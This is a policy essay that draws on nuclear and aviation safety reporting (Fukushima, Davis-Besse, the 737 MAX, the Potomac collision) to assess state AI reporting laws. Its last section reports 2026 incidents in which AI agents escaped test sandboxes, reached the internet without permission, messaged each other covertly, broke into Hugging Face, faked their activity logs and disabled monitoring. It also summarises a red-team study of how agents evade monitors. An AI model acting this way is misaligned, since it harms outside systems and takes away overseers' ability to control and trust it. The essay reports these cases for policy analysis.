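Japan's two official inquiries, one by a government committee and one by an independent commission of the National Diet, established how the warning about Fukushima stalled. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

In 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. The official tsunami estimate for the Fukushima Daiichi plant was 5.7 metres, and its main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level.

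| Date | What TEPCO did | What NISA did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Began a safety recheck | Told all operators to recheck their plants against new guidelines on earthquakes and tsunamis |
| March 2008 | Calculated, using the 2002 warning, that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres; filed an interim report that left out tsunamis | Received the interim report without the estimate |
| July 2008 | Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, asked for more study by a civil engineering society before any protective work | Remained unaware of the estimate |
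| About September 2009 | Told NISA about a different estimate of roughly 8 to 9 metres, based on a tsunami in the year 869 | Did not require protective work |
| 7 March 2011 | Told NISA about the 15.7-metre estimate | Discussed it with TEPCO but did not order immediate work |

Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. The water disabled most of the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

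In the TEPCO executives' defence, the 2002 warning was contested, the calculation was provisional, and asking experts to check the method is normal practice. But the company didn't take even cheap precautions while it waited. It had also postponed the plant's final recheck report, which would have had to cover tsunamis, from 2009 to January 2016.

### What a deadline would have changed

TEPCO could delay handing over the estimate because it had no fixed deadline. A duty that depends on an event or on the importance of a finding would have been easier to avoid than a fixed deadline. Under the NRC's two-day rule, for example, a company must report information that it has itself identified as having significant implications for safety. TEPCO could have said that it had not yet decided whether the estimate was credible.

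A fixed schedule removes that choice. The company must list its assessments by a set date, whether or not it believes them, and can attach its doubts. If TEPCO had been required to report every assessment quarterly, NISA would have had the 15.7-metre figure by the start of July 2008, more than 32 months before the tsunami.

Even the slow American schedule might have been enough. Each safety analysis update can omit the six months before it is filed, and the next may come 24 months later, so a finding that just misses one update can go unreported for 30 months. On that schedule, TEPCO's March 2008 estimate would have reached the regulator by September 2010. The American rule would probably have covered the estimate, since TEPCO made it as part of a recheck that NISA had requested.

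Either period was long enough for some protective work at Fukushima. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or moved some generators and batteries uphill. At the Tokai No. 2 plant, about 110 kilometres to the south, the operator raised the walls around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The 2011 tsunami rose above the height of the old walls but not the new ones, and enough pumps survived to cool the reactor.

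But NISA might not have required any of this. The Diet commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. NISA did little when it heard the lower estimate in 2009, although a wave of that height would have reached the cooling pumps on the shore. It also let the recheck run years past its deadline. The commission blamed collusion among the government, regulators and TEPCO. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, told Nilsen that years of collusion and "self-inspections" had allowed safety problems to persist.

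Japan's Supreme Court considered a similar question in 2022 and ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that the government would probably have ordered a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate. That wall would probably have failed, because the real earthquake was much larger than estimated and the wave came over a different side of the site. One justice, Mamoru Miura, dissented and argued that the government could also have required watertight buildings.

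Miura's argument is persuasive because a company that doubts its estimate has good reason to add protection that does not depend on the wave's exact height or direction. Still, a reporting deadline alone would probably not have saved the plant. TEPCO would no longer have controlled when NISA learned of the danger, but NISA would still have had to act. The plant would have had a better chance if NISA had also had to respond to TEPCO in writing by a fixed date, or if a second body with no interest in promoting nuclear power had also received the estimate. State AI laws could include both safeguards.

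TEPCO's staff might also never have calculated the wave's height if they had known the number would go straight to NISA. Regulators can prevent this by requiring the assessment as well as the report, as NISA did in 2006, but then they have to enforce the deadline.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

The Fukushima estimate was accurate enough to be useful but arrived too late. At Davis-Besse, the NRC received reports on time, but some of them were false.

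Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, which cools its fuel with water containing boric acid. Metal tubes for the control rods pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. One of these tubes cracked and leaked, and over several years the acid ate through the steel around it. In March 2002, workers repairing the tube found a hole about six inches deep. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had raised the probability of core damage over a year by about 0.6 percentage points.

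The plant's performance indicators had all been green. One of them accurately measured leaks of cooling water, but this leak was so small that the total stayed well below the limit. That indicator didn't measure how the leaking acid was corroding the steel.

FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, did worse in its written statements. In August 2001, after inspectors found cracked tubes at another plant, the NRC used section 50.54(f) to demand signed answers under oath from the owners of all such reactors about their inspections. Hardened acid deposits had hidden part of the lid at Davis-Besse, but FirstEnergy described its past inspections of the lid as more complete than they had been. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC had already fined it $5.45 million.

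NRC staff had doubts about the plant and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy objected, and the NRC let it run until 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the cost to the company had strongly influenced that decision.

Resident inspectors had not prevented the problem either. Rust and acid had been clogging air filters inside the plant, and photographs from 2000 showed reddish deposits running down from the lid. NRC staff had access to this evidence but did not recognise its importance. INPO also missed the hole during its confidential visits.

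FirstEnergy did not know about the hole at Davis-Besse, so honest reports would not have been enough to reveal it, though the case is usually told as a story about a company that lied. The hole came to light because the NRC asked a specific question and people then examined the metal during a shutdown. States can do much less to check an AI summary. Some AI companies have agreed to let in outside assessors, but no state has its own inspectors inside a developer.

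A state without inspectors should still ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. A statement like "We monitor our internal models" resembles FirstEnergy's statements about its inspections. If a developer had to report the share of internal use that its monitors covered and list the systems they could not monitor, it would have to look for gaps in its monitoring. An official could also ask to see the logs for a few days chosen at random. The developer might refuse, but the official would learn something from the refusal.

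### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with AI is closest on incentives. TEPCO and FirstEnergy knew more about their plants than their regulators did, and both faced large costs if they disclosed a problem. AI developers are in the same position. Nuclear regulation and the state AI laws differ in their legal powers, their methods for measuring risk and how fast the technology they cover changes.

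**Licensing.** A nuclear company needs a licence to operate, and the NRC can suspend that licence, so the company has a strong reason to answer the NRC's questions. The company may change a plant without prior approval only if the change passes certain tests, such as raising the likelihood of an accident no more than minimally. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let companies use numerical risk estimates to pass that test. An AI developer in California, New York or Illinois needs no approval before its staff start using a new model, so a worrying summary does not by itself stop them from using it.

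**Measuring risk.** Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of an accident by combining the frequency of a triggering event with the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 100 years, and each of two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant would lose all power once in a million years (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). A regulator can check each number against decades of records. Plants with one newer type of licence must upgrade these assessments every four years.

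AI developers have no such records. They can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and nobody knows how often the test conditions will arise in real use. Officials therefore cannot check a risk rating by recalculating it, and developers have to explain the reasoning behind it in their summary.

But the nuclear advantage is smaller than it looks. If a flood that comes once in 1,000 years would knock out both generators and the outside supply, the plant loses all power at least that often, a thousand times as often as the first calculation suggested. The arithmetic was correct but left out the flood, as happened at Fukushima. An AI developer can make the same mistake by counting two monitors as independent safeguards when both rely on a model with the same blind spot.

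AI models change much faster than nuclear reactors. American reactors are about 42 years old on average, according to Nilsen, and their basic designs rarely change, so a two-year-old safety analysis will still describe most of the plant. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so developers could build, use and replace several models between two updates on a nuclear schedule. Relative to the pace of change, a quarterly AI report is closer to the nuclear system's ten-yearly review than to its hourly notifications.

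The NRC also has a large technical staff to read what plants send, which the state offices lack. But NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", FedScoop reported. The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs. A state with a small team of AI specialists could lose its expertise much faster, since two or three resignations might be enough.

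## Aviation: confidentiality that encourages candour, and data that nobody acted on

TEPCO and FirstEnergy stood to lose money by telling their regulators about a danger. American aviation tries to weaken the motive to stay silent, at least for individuals. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes in confidence, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, mostly agrees not to punish them. They have filed more than two million reports. But the FAA still did not learn of a dangerous change to the Boeing 737 MAX, and it overlooked years of close encounters between aircraft near Washington that were recorded in its own data.

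### Reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

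The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975 and passed it to NASA, the space agency, within a year. It recognised that its own power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from a pilots' association. NASA has no such power. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles a report:

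1. Someone who works in aviation describes a mistake or a hazard.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that somebody should fix, NASA can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.
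5. The reports that NASA has analysed in detail go into a public database.

The protection from penalties is limited. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule if it learns of the violation some other way. It waives the fine or licence suspension only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. The pilot must also have filed the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

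NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023, when the year's total was 106,087. Online filing and reports forwarded by airlines probably account for some of this growth, so it doesn't prove that the protection works. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent out 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA can't order anyone to make changes, but after one alert Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots might miss in bad weather.

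The system has also struggled to keep up with the reports it receives. In an older InvestigateWest article, Linda Connell, then its director, said its funding had been flat since 1997. Her staff read every report but fully processed only about 20% of them.

ASRS publishes hazards without identifying who reported them. The state AI laws do roughly the opposite, because the agency knows which company wrote a summary but the public can't read about the danger.

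### What airlines share

Airlines also run their own programmes. The fullest recent account of them is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The NTSB examined the programmes to find out why none of them had prevented the collision near Washington.

| Programme | Source of the information | Protection | Limits |
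|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Voluntary reports by airline employees | Nobody may use an accepted report as grounds for discipline, and federal rules protect it from public disclosure | Excludes gross negligence, crime, drug or alcohol use, and deliberate falsification |
| Flight operations quality assurance | Aircraft data recorders | Only the airline and the national data programme below can see the data | Covers only what the aircraft records |
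| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | Data from more than 250 airlines, manufacturers and other participants | A contractor removes identities, and participants see combined results | Outsiders, including accident investigators, get little access |

Besides these voluntary programmes, federal rules require airlines to run a safety management system. They must look for hazards in their own operations, decide how to control them and check whether the controls work. An airline that finds a hazard must notify anyone involved who could help to reduce it. California's AI law does not directly require AI developers to look for hazards in this way.

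The confidentiality limits what accident investigators can see and publish. Under an agreement from 2012, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only for information related to specific US airline accidents. The programme's board must approve each request, and the NTSB can't publish what it receives until the board has reviewed it. So even the official investigators of a crash that killed 67 people saw only summaries of some of the data.

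### Does a regulator's access make companies less candid?

Opponents of compulsory reporting can argue that it makes risk assessments less candid. If a company's staff know that a state official will read their assessment, they may write it with that official in mind and discuss worrying results by telephone instead. The company's own managers would then have a worse account of the danger than before.

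In research cited by the NTSB, pilots often gave fear of the consequences as a reason for not filing reports. The FAA gave up its own reporting programme for a similar reason. A former quality specialist at the control tower of Washington's Reagan National Airport told investigators that managers had often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". She said she suffered retaliation for raising safety problems.

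But ASAP is good evidence that people will report candidly to a regulator under the right conditions. A committee reviews each report. At PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner in the Washington collision, the committee included representatives of the FAA, the company and the pilots' union. Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline employees filed 16,116 ASAP reports related to Reagan National alone. The FAA's presence evidently did not deter them, probably because the rules limit the action anyone can take against the person who files.

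Removing fear is not always enough to get people to report. Army helicopter crews near Washington told the NTSB that they felt comfortable raising safety concerns, yet pilots in their brigade had filed no formal hazard reports in the year before the collision. Pilots in the research also mentioned the effort of filing and doubts that a report would change anything. An AI agency that never responded to a summary would give developers the same excuse to put little work into the next one.

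The aviation evidence doesn't test the objection directly, because it doesn't compare assessments a company wrote for a regulator with similar ones it wrote only for itself. Most of it also concerns individuals rather than companies. A pilot who misread an altitude gains nothing from the error and mainly fears losing a licence, so a promise not to punish removes most of the motive for hiding it. A company that assesses its own product fears that the regulator will respond to the finding by, for example, demanding more tests or delaying a launch, and the regulator can't promise to ignore the finding without defeating the purpose of asking for it.

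A state could still borrow a narrow version of NASA's rule by waiving any penalty for an honest mistake in an earlier summary if the developer corrected it within 10 days of discovering it. Such a rule should encourage companies to admit mistakes like the one Anthropic discovered, in which its biological-weapons filters had been off for some contractors' chats. The waiver should not cover a result that the company knew about and left out.

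### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Faulty sensor data set it off repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to check its own work. The agency authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. In an internal Boeing survey that month, 39% of the authorised employees said they had experienced undue pressure.

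The committee's Republicans did not endorse the report. Their senior member, Sam Graves, said the Democrats had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and worked backwards, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. His objection is a reason to treat the committee's judgements with caution, but much of the account below comes from Boeing's own emails and records.

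| Date | Inside Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing never sent the FAA this result |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim | Some of Boeing's documents called MCAS new, but others did not |
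| 30 March 2016, 8.00 a.m. | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds | The official responsible for the manuals did not know |
| 30 March 2016, 11.16 a.m. | Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The same official agreed, still unaware of the redesign |

The redesign also let MCAS move more than four times as much as before. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within four seconds, it gave the system a less critical safety rating, which spared it more complex assessments. These details come from an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general, who also found that Boeing did not point out the changes to the FAA's certification engineers (Insurance Journal, 2020).

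The FAA's understanding of the software was therefore out of date well before the aircraft carried passengers. A later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The audit also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process left a gap because the FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). An international panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function (AVweb, *Review Panel*).

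Boeing's engineers recorded the "catastrophic" simulator result in an internal document and repeated it in six updates between 2015 and 2018. They may have been frank because they didn't expect the FAA to read the document, as an opponent of regulators' access could argue, but their frankness did not lead Boeing to fix the problem. The FAA couldn't step in because it never saw the result. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing's staff had not passed it on because no rule specifically required them to.

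Boeing would have had a motive to mislead the FAA even if its disclosures had been kept from the public. Its tracking database contained the complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because a new term could mean new manuals and training. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and the FAA could have refused to allow that. A state that receives AI summaries has no comparable decision to make, so developers have less reason to mislead it than Boeing had to mislead the FAA. For the same reason, the state can do less with accurate information.

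The case for updates triggered by change is much clearer. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, about a year after the redesign. With a complete quarterly report on 1 July 2016, it would have learned about the stronger MCAS eight months before certification. Under a 14-day rule like the one Delaney and colleagues propose for AI, it would have learned by 13 April 2016.

Neither deadline would have helped the official who received the request about the manual, because it came only three hours and 16 minutes after the redesign. A rule that anyone asking a regulator for a decision must first confirm that the regulator's description of the system is still correct might have helped. The committee could not establish whether the pilot who sent the request knew about the redesign, but such a rule would have required him to ask.

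The word "significant" also needs replacing, because it lets a company avoid reporting a change by deciding that the change isn't significant. A better trigger for AI developers would be any change that makes a specific statement in the last summary untrue. Suppose a developer told a state that its internal model could work for at most two hours without human review, and then raised the limit to eight. The developer would have to send an update even if it thought the longer limit was safe. Under the same rule, Boeing would have had to report its fourfold increase if the FAA had held the old figure. But the rule works only if summaries contain such figures.

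### 15,214 close encounters

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land at Reagan National, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

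The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a published riverside path that passed under the approach to runway 33. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter over the eastern shoreline at the maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent. Farther from the shore, the gap was smaller. The Black Hawk was above 200 feet, and its crew probably didn't know, because the altimeter was likely reading about 100 feet too low.

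Within weeks of the crash, ASIAS gave investigators a count of earlier encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month.

That figure, which news reports often quote, overstates the number of near collisions. It comes from radar, which doesn't show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping apart as the rules allowed. Even so, in 85 of the encounters, or about two a month, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. A mistake by either crew on that route could kill everyone on an airliner.

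The FAA and the airlines had several other warnings, and each failed for a different reason.

| Warning | What it contained | Why it did not lead to a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data | Thousands of close encounters | Nobody routinely added them up |
| Automated risk reports | 874 for the area from June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA reviewers looked mainly for broken rules, and classed none of them as a near midair collision |
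| Cockpit commands to climb or descend | 13.9 per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7 | The equipment doesn't issue these commands to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, so it missed encounters close to the runway |
| Pilots' ASAP reports | About 18 a year describing close calls with helicopters | PSA and the unions reviewed such reports without identifying a raised risk of collision |
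| Tower controllers' proposals | Move or abolish the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport | Managers higher up did not adopt them, and the controllers recalled getting no explanation |

Judged by cockpit commands, Reagan National looked safer than average and ranked 114th of 257 airports. The figure was accurate, but it left out the low altitudes where aircraft were closest to Route 4. Davis-Besse's green indicators had a similar gap.

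FAA rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, which could have found the problem without sophisticated analysis. A reviewer who compared the route chart with the approach path would have seen how little space separated the two paths. The FAA could not show the NTSB that anyone had carried out these reviews.

Controllers at the tower had analysed the danger after a near miss in 2013. They formed a group with helicopter operators, identified the places where collisions were most likely and proposed changes. They also asked the FAA to mark these "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, partly because it used the term only for hazards on the ground. The managers who could change the route didn't have to give the controllers a reasoned answer.

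Confidentiality was only part of the problem. PSA could not see the radar data on close encounters, and helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had triggered an airliner's alarm. One operator changed its procedures once it found out. But NASA's public database already held 33 reports of close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. In the latest, from April 2024, a pilot asked for better separation from helicopters along the river.

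The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly tell the operators involved. Incidents can't be counted consistently without an agreed definition, and the AI summaries have none. One developer might report every time a model tried to get around a restriction, while another reported only the attempts that succeeded. To track whether such behaviour was becoming more common, an agency would have to define it first and ask every developer for the same count.

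The states could not blame the volume of data for a missed warning. If five developers each filed four summaries a year, an agency would receive 20, which one qualified person could read and compare. But California does not require anyone to review them, and the case of West, Texas, shows that officials can hold a filing without acting on it.

An AI agency should also be able to warn other developers, as NASA's alerts warn airports and airlines. If one company reported that a model had found a way to switch off its monitoring, competitors using similar software would need to know within days. An alert could describe the weakness without naming the company, though competitors might guess. None of the three state laws expressly authorizes officials to send one. Without that power, a second company could have an accident that the first had narrowly avoided, as TWA's crew did in 1974.

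## The AI incidents of 2026: what periodic reports would have caught

California's reporting law had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar cases. State officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not require an incident report, so the quarterly summary was the only regular filing from which they might have learned about such behaviour in an unreleased model.

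### Six months of disclosures

The agents had been getting around OpenAI's restrictions for two months before the break-in. The dates up to 21 July come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents without permission |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices such activity in late May |
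| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that agents caused, and testing later resumes |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and investigates |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| From 30 July | Anthropic, then Meta, disclose that their models entered outside systems during tests |
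| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| Early October | OpenAI reports that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring |
| 22 October | METR reports gaps in OpenAI's monitoring |

OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. The model that did most of the work was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so California's public report on new models would not have covered it.

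Anthropic's models got onto the internet because of mistakes in how the tests were set up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they entered the production systems of three organisations and that Anthropic did not notice at first. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, not a new attack. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, although its agents had started sending each other unauthorised messages during such runs in May. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run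 of its most capable models.

### Did the law require an incident report?

Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face hack, so it could count as a critical safety incident only if a model had deceived its developer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Writing in July 2026, Arnold and Llerena divided the deception category into three conditions and found each one uncertain (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

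1. **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their activity. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so this condition now looks satisfied.
2. **The deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena have the better reading, because the test was meant to provoke hacking on set tasks and not deception of OpenAI. The activity in May also began in training, so an exception for evaluations would not obviously apply to it.
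3. **The deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was so far below the law's thresholds. But the condition concerns future risk, and an autonomous cyberattack is one of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot".

The case for requiring a report is therefore stronger than Cal OES acknowledged, though a court could still decide against it on the third condition. Snow gave his answer 16 days before the evidence of faked logs became public. A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the law's narrow scope to Mission Local, saying that legislators had not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

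Arnold and Llerena also criticise the law for requiring developers to report an event only if it involved deception and showed increased risk, because officials often need the details in a report to decide whether an event meets those conditions.

The Anthropic cases are weaker candidates. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but had not tried to conceal anything. Without concealment, the deception category probably doesn't apply.

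OpenAI's disclosure in early October may come closest to the legal wording. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company had discovered that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, catastrophic risk would be the only part of the legal wording still in question. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

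### What the summaries had to mention

The summaries cover assessments, not incidents, so a developer could leave out a break-in until it had analysed what the break-in meant for catastrophic risk.

The table assumes that summaries were due on the first day of each calendar quarter and that the models exceeded the computing threshold. The filings are confidential, so every entry except Cal OES's answer on Hugging Face is an inference from the wording of the law.

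| Event | Critical safety incident? | Did a summary have to mention it? | First filing date after the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised internet access in May | Doubtful | Only if OpenAI had assessed the risk | 1 July |
| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to Cal OES | Only as part of a risk assessment | 1 October |
| Anthropic's cases | Probably not | Only as part of a risk assessment | 1 October |
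| OpenAI's finding in August that its Astra model had crossed a danger threshold | No | Very probably | 1 October |
| Unmonitored training runs | No, because a weakness is not an incident | Only if an assessment discussed them | Any date before OpenAI fixed the gap |

The state's best chance of a useful warning was the July filing date, 36 days after an agent first reached the internet and 10 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, an OpenAI team had already seen the behaviour. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI conceded some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

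But a summary that met the legal minimum would probably have missed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Whoever wrote a summary for the state a few days earlier probably wouldn't have known either, and could have sincerely reported that risks remained low.

A fixed question might have changed that. Suppose California had asked every developer whether any internal model had got past a restriction on its internet access or communications that quarter. Someone at OpenAI would have had to ask the teams running the models, and one of those teams knew the answer was yes. Those who handled the outage might then have recognised a pattern. Most of the benefit would have come from OpenAI collecting the answer, before state officials read it.

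Cal OES could have done less, because it had no power to stop the tests or demand the logs. But it could have asked whether OpenAI had closed the agents' route to the internet, and told state departments to expect more capable automated attacks. Newsom ordered such preparations after the companies' disclosures. According to the Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Governor Announces New AI Cyber Defense Program to Protect California’s Critical Infrastructure*, he directed agencies to strengthen their coordination and expand defences for local governments. With a confidential warning on 1 July, the state could have started that work earlier.

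The summaries best suit cases like Astra, in which the company had assessed a dangerous ability in a model it had not released. OpenAI said in August that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it paused some internal work until it had better security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state would have received a summary on 1 October, weeks after the public knew. Legislators could shorten that delay without requiring new testing by restoring the 15-day report on newly crossed thresholds that they cut from SB 53.

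Voluntary disclosure revealed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's first three cases and Astra sooner than a quarterly summary would have. Compulsory summaries could still be useful, because nobody outside the companies knows which events they have kept to themselves. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. A summary due on 1 July could have included it, if OpenAI knew about it by then.

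### How the state found out more

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which is responsible for AI, but she had no public count of the filings to check. She said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports.

The hearing agenda, in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), gave Anthropic and OpenAI a 50-minute session that ended with questions from members. The legislators could question the companies openly about the incidents because the companies had already disclosed them publicly.

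Attorney General Rob Bonta used his general powers to obtain information. He opened a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California can therefore demand documents without first suing, which partly makes up for Cal OES's lack of power, but Bonta used the subpoena only after a public scandal.

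Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and describes the hack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also accused OpenAI of failing to provide detailed information on dozens of the other incidents. No court has yet ruled on any of this. If he is right, even a subpoena did not get the state a full account, and a duty to keep a standard record of each incident would have helped more than another deadline.

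### Is a quarterly schedule too slow?

Critics can point to the speed of the attack. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers three days later. Neither a quarterly nor a monthly report could have interrupted that.

But event-triggered reports would not have interrupted the break-in either. Their deadlines run from discovery, and OpenAI did not discover the activity until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. California's 15-day limit would have given OpenAI until 3 August to report. A 48-hour limit would have expired on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

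The conditions that made the attack possible lasted much longer. Sixty days passed between the agents' first unauthorised message and the break-in, and a period that long has about a two-in-three chance of including a quarterly filing date. The gap in monitoring also persisted. OpenAI presumably knew which training runs its monitors covered, so it could have answered a routine question about that coverage.

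Arnold and Llerena want periodic reports on unreleased models partly for this reason. They want companies to report the most severe incidents to law enforcement quickly and to have more time for the rest, so that staff can deal with a breach before writing about it. If reporting quickly might interfere with the response, the company would first send only a simple notice. They also object to some states' restrictions on officials sharing what they learn about internal use, since the federal government would usually have to handle a threat to national security.

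The objection about speed is therefore a good reason to add short notices between the quarterly reports, but not to drop the reports, which are better suited to finding weaknesses that last for months.

### What California proposes to change

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could create a "moat" protecting established developers from newer ones. His objection is weak while the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would matter more if legislators lowered that limit.

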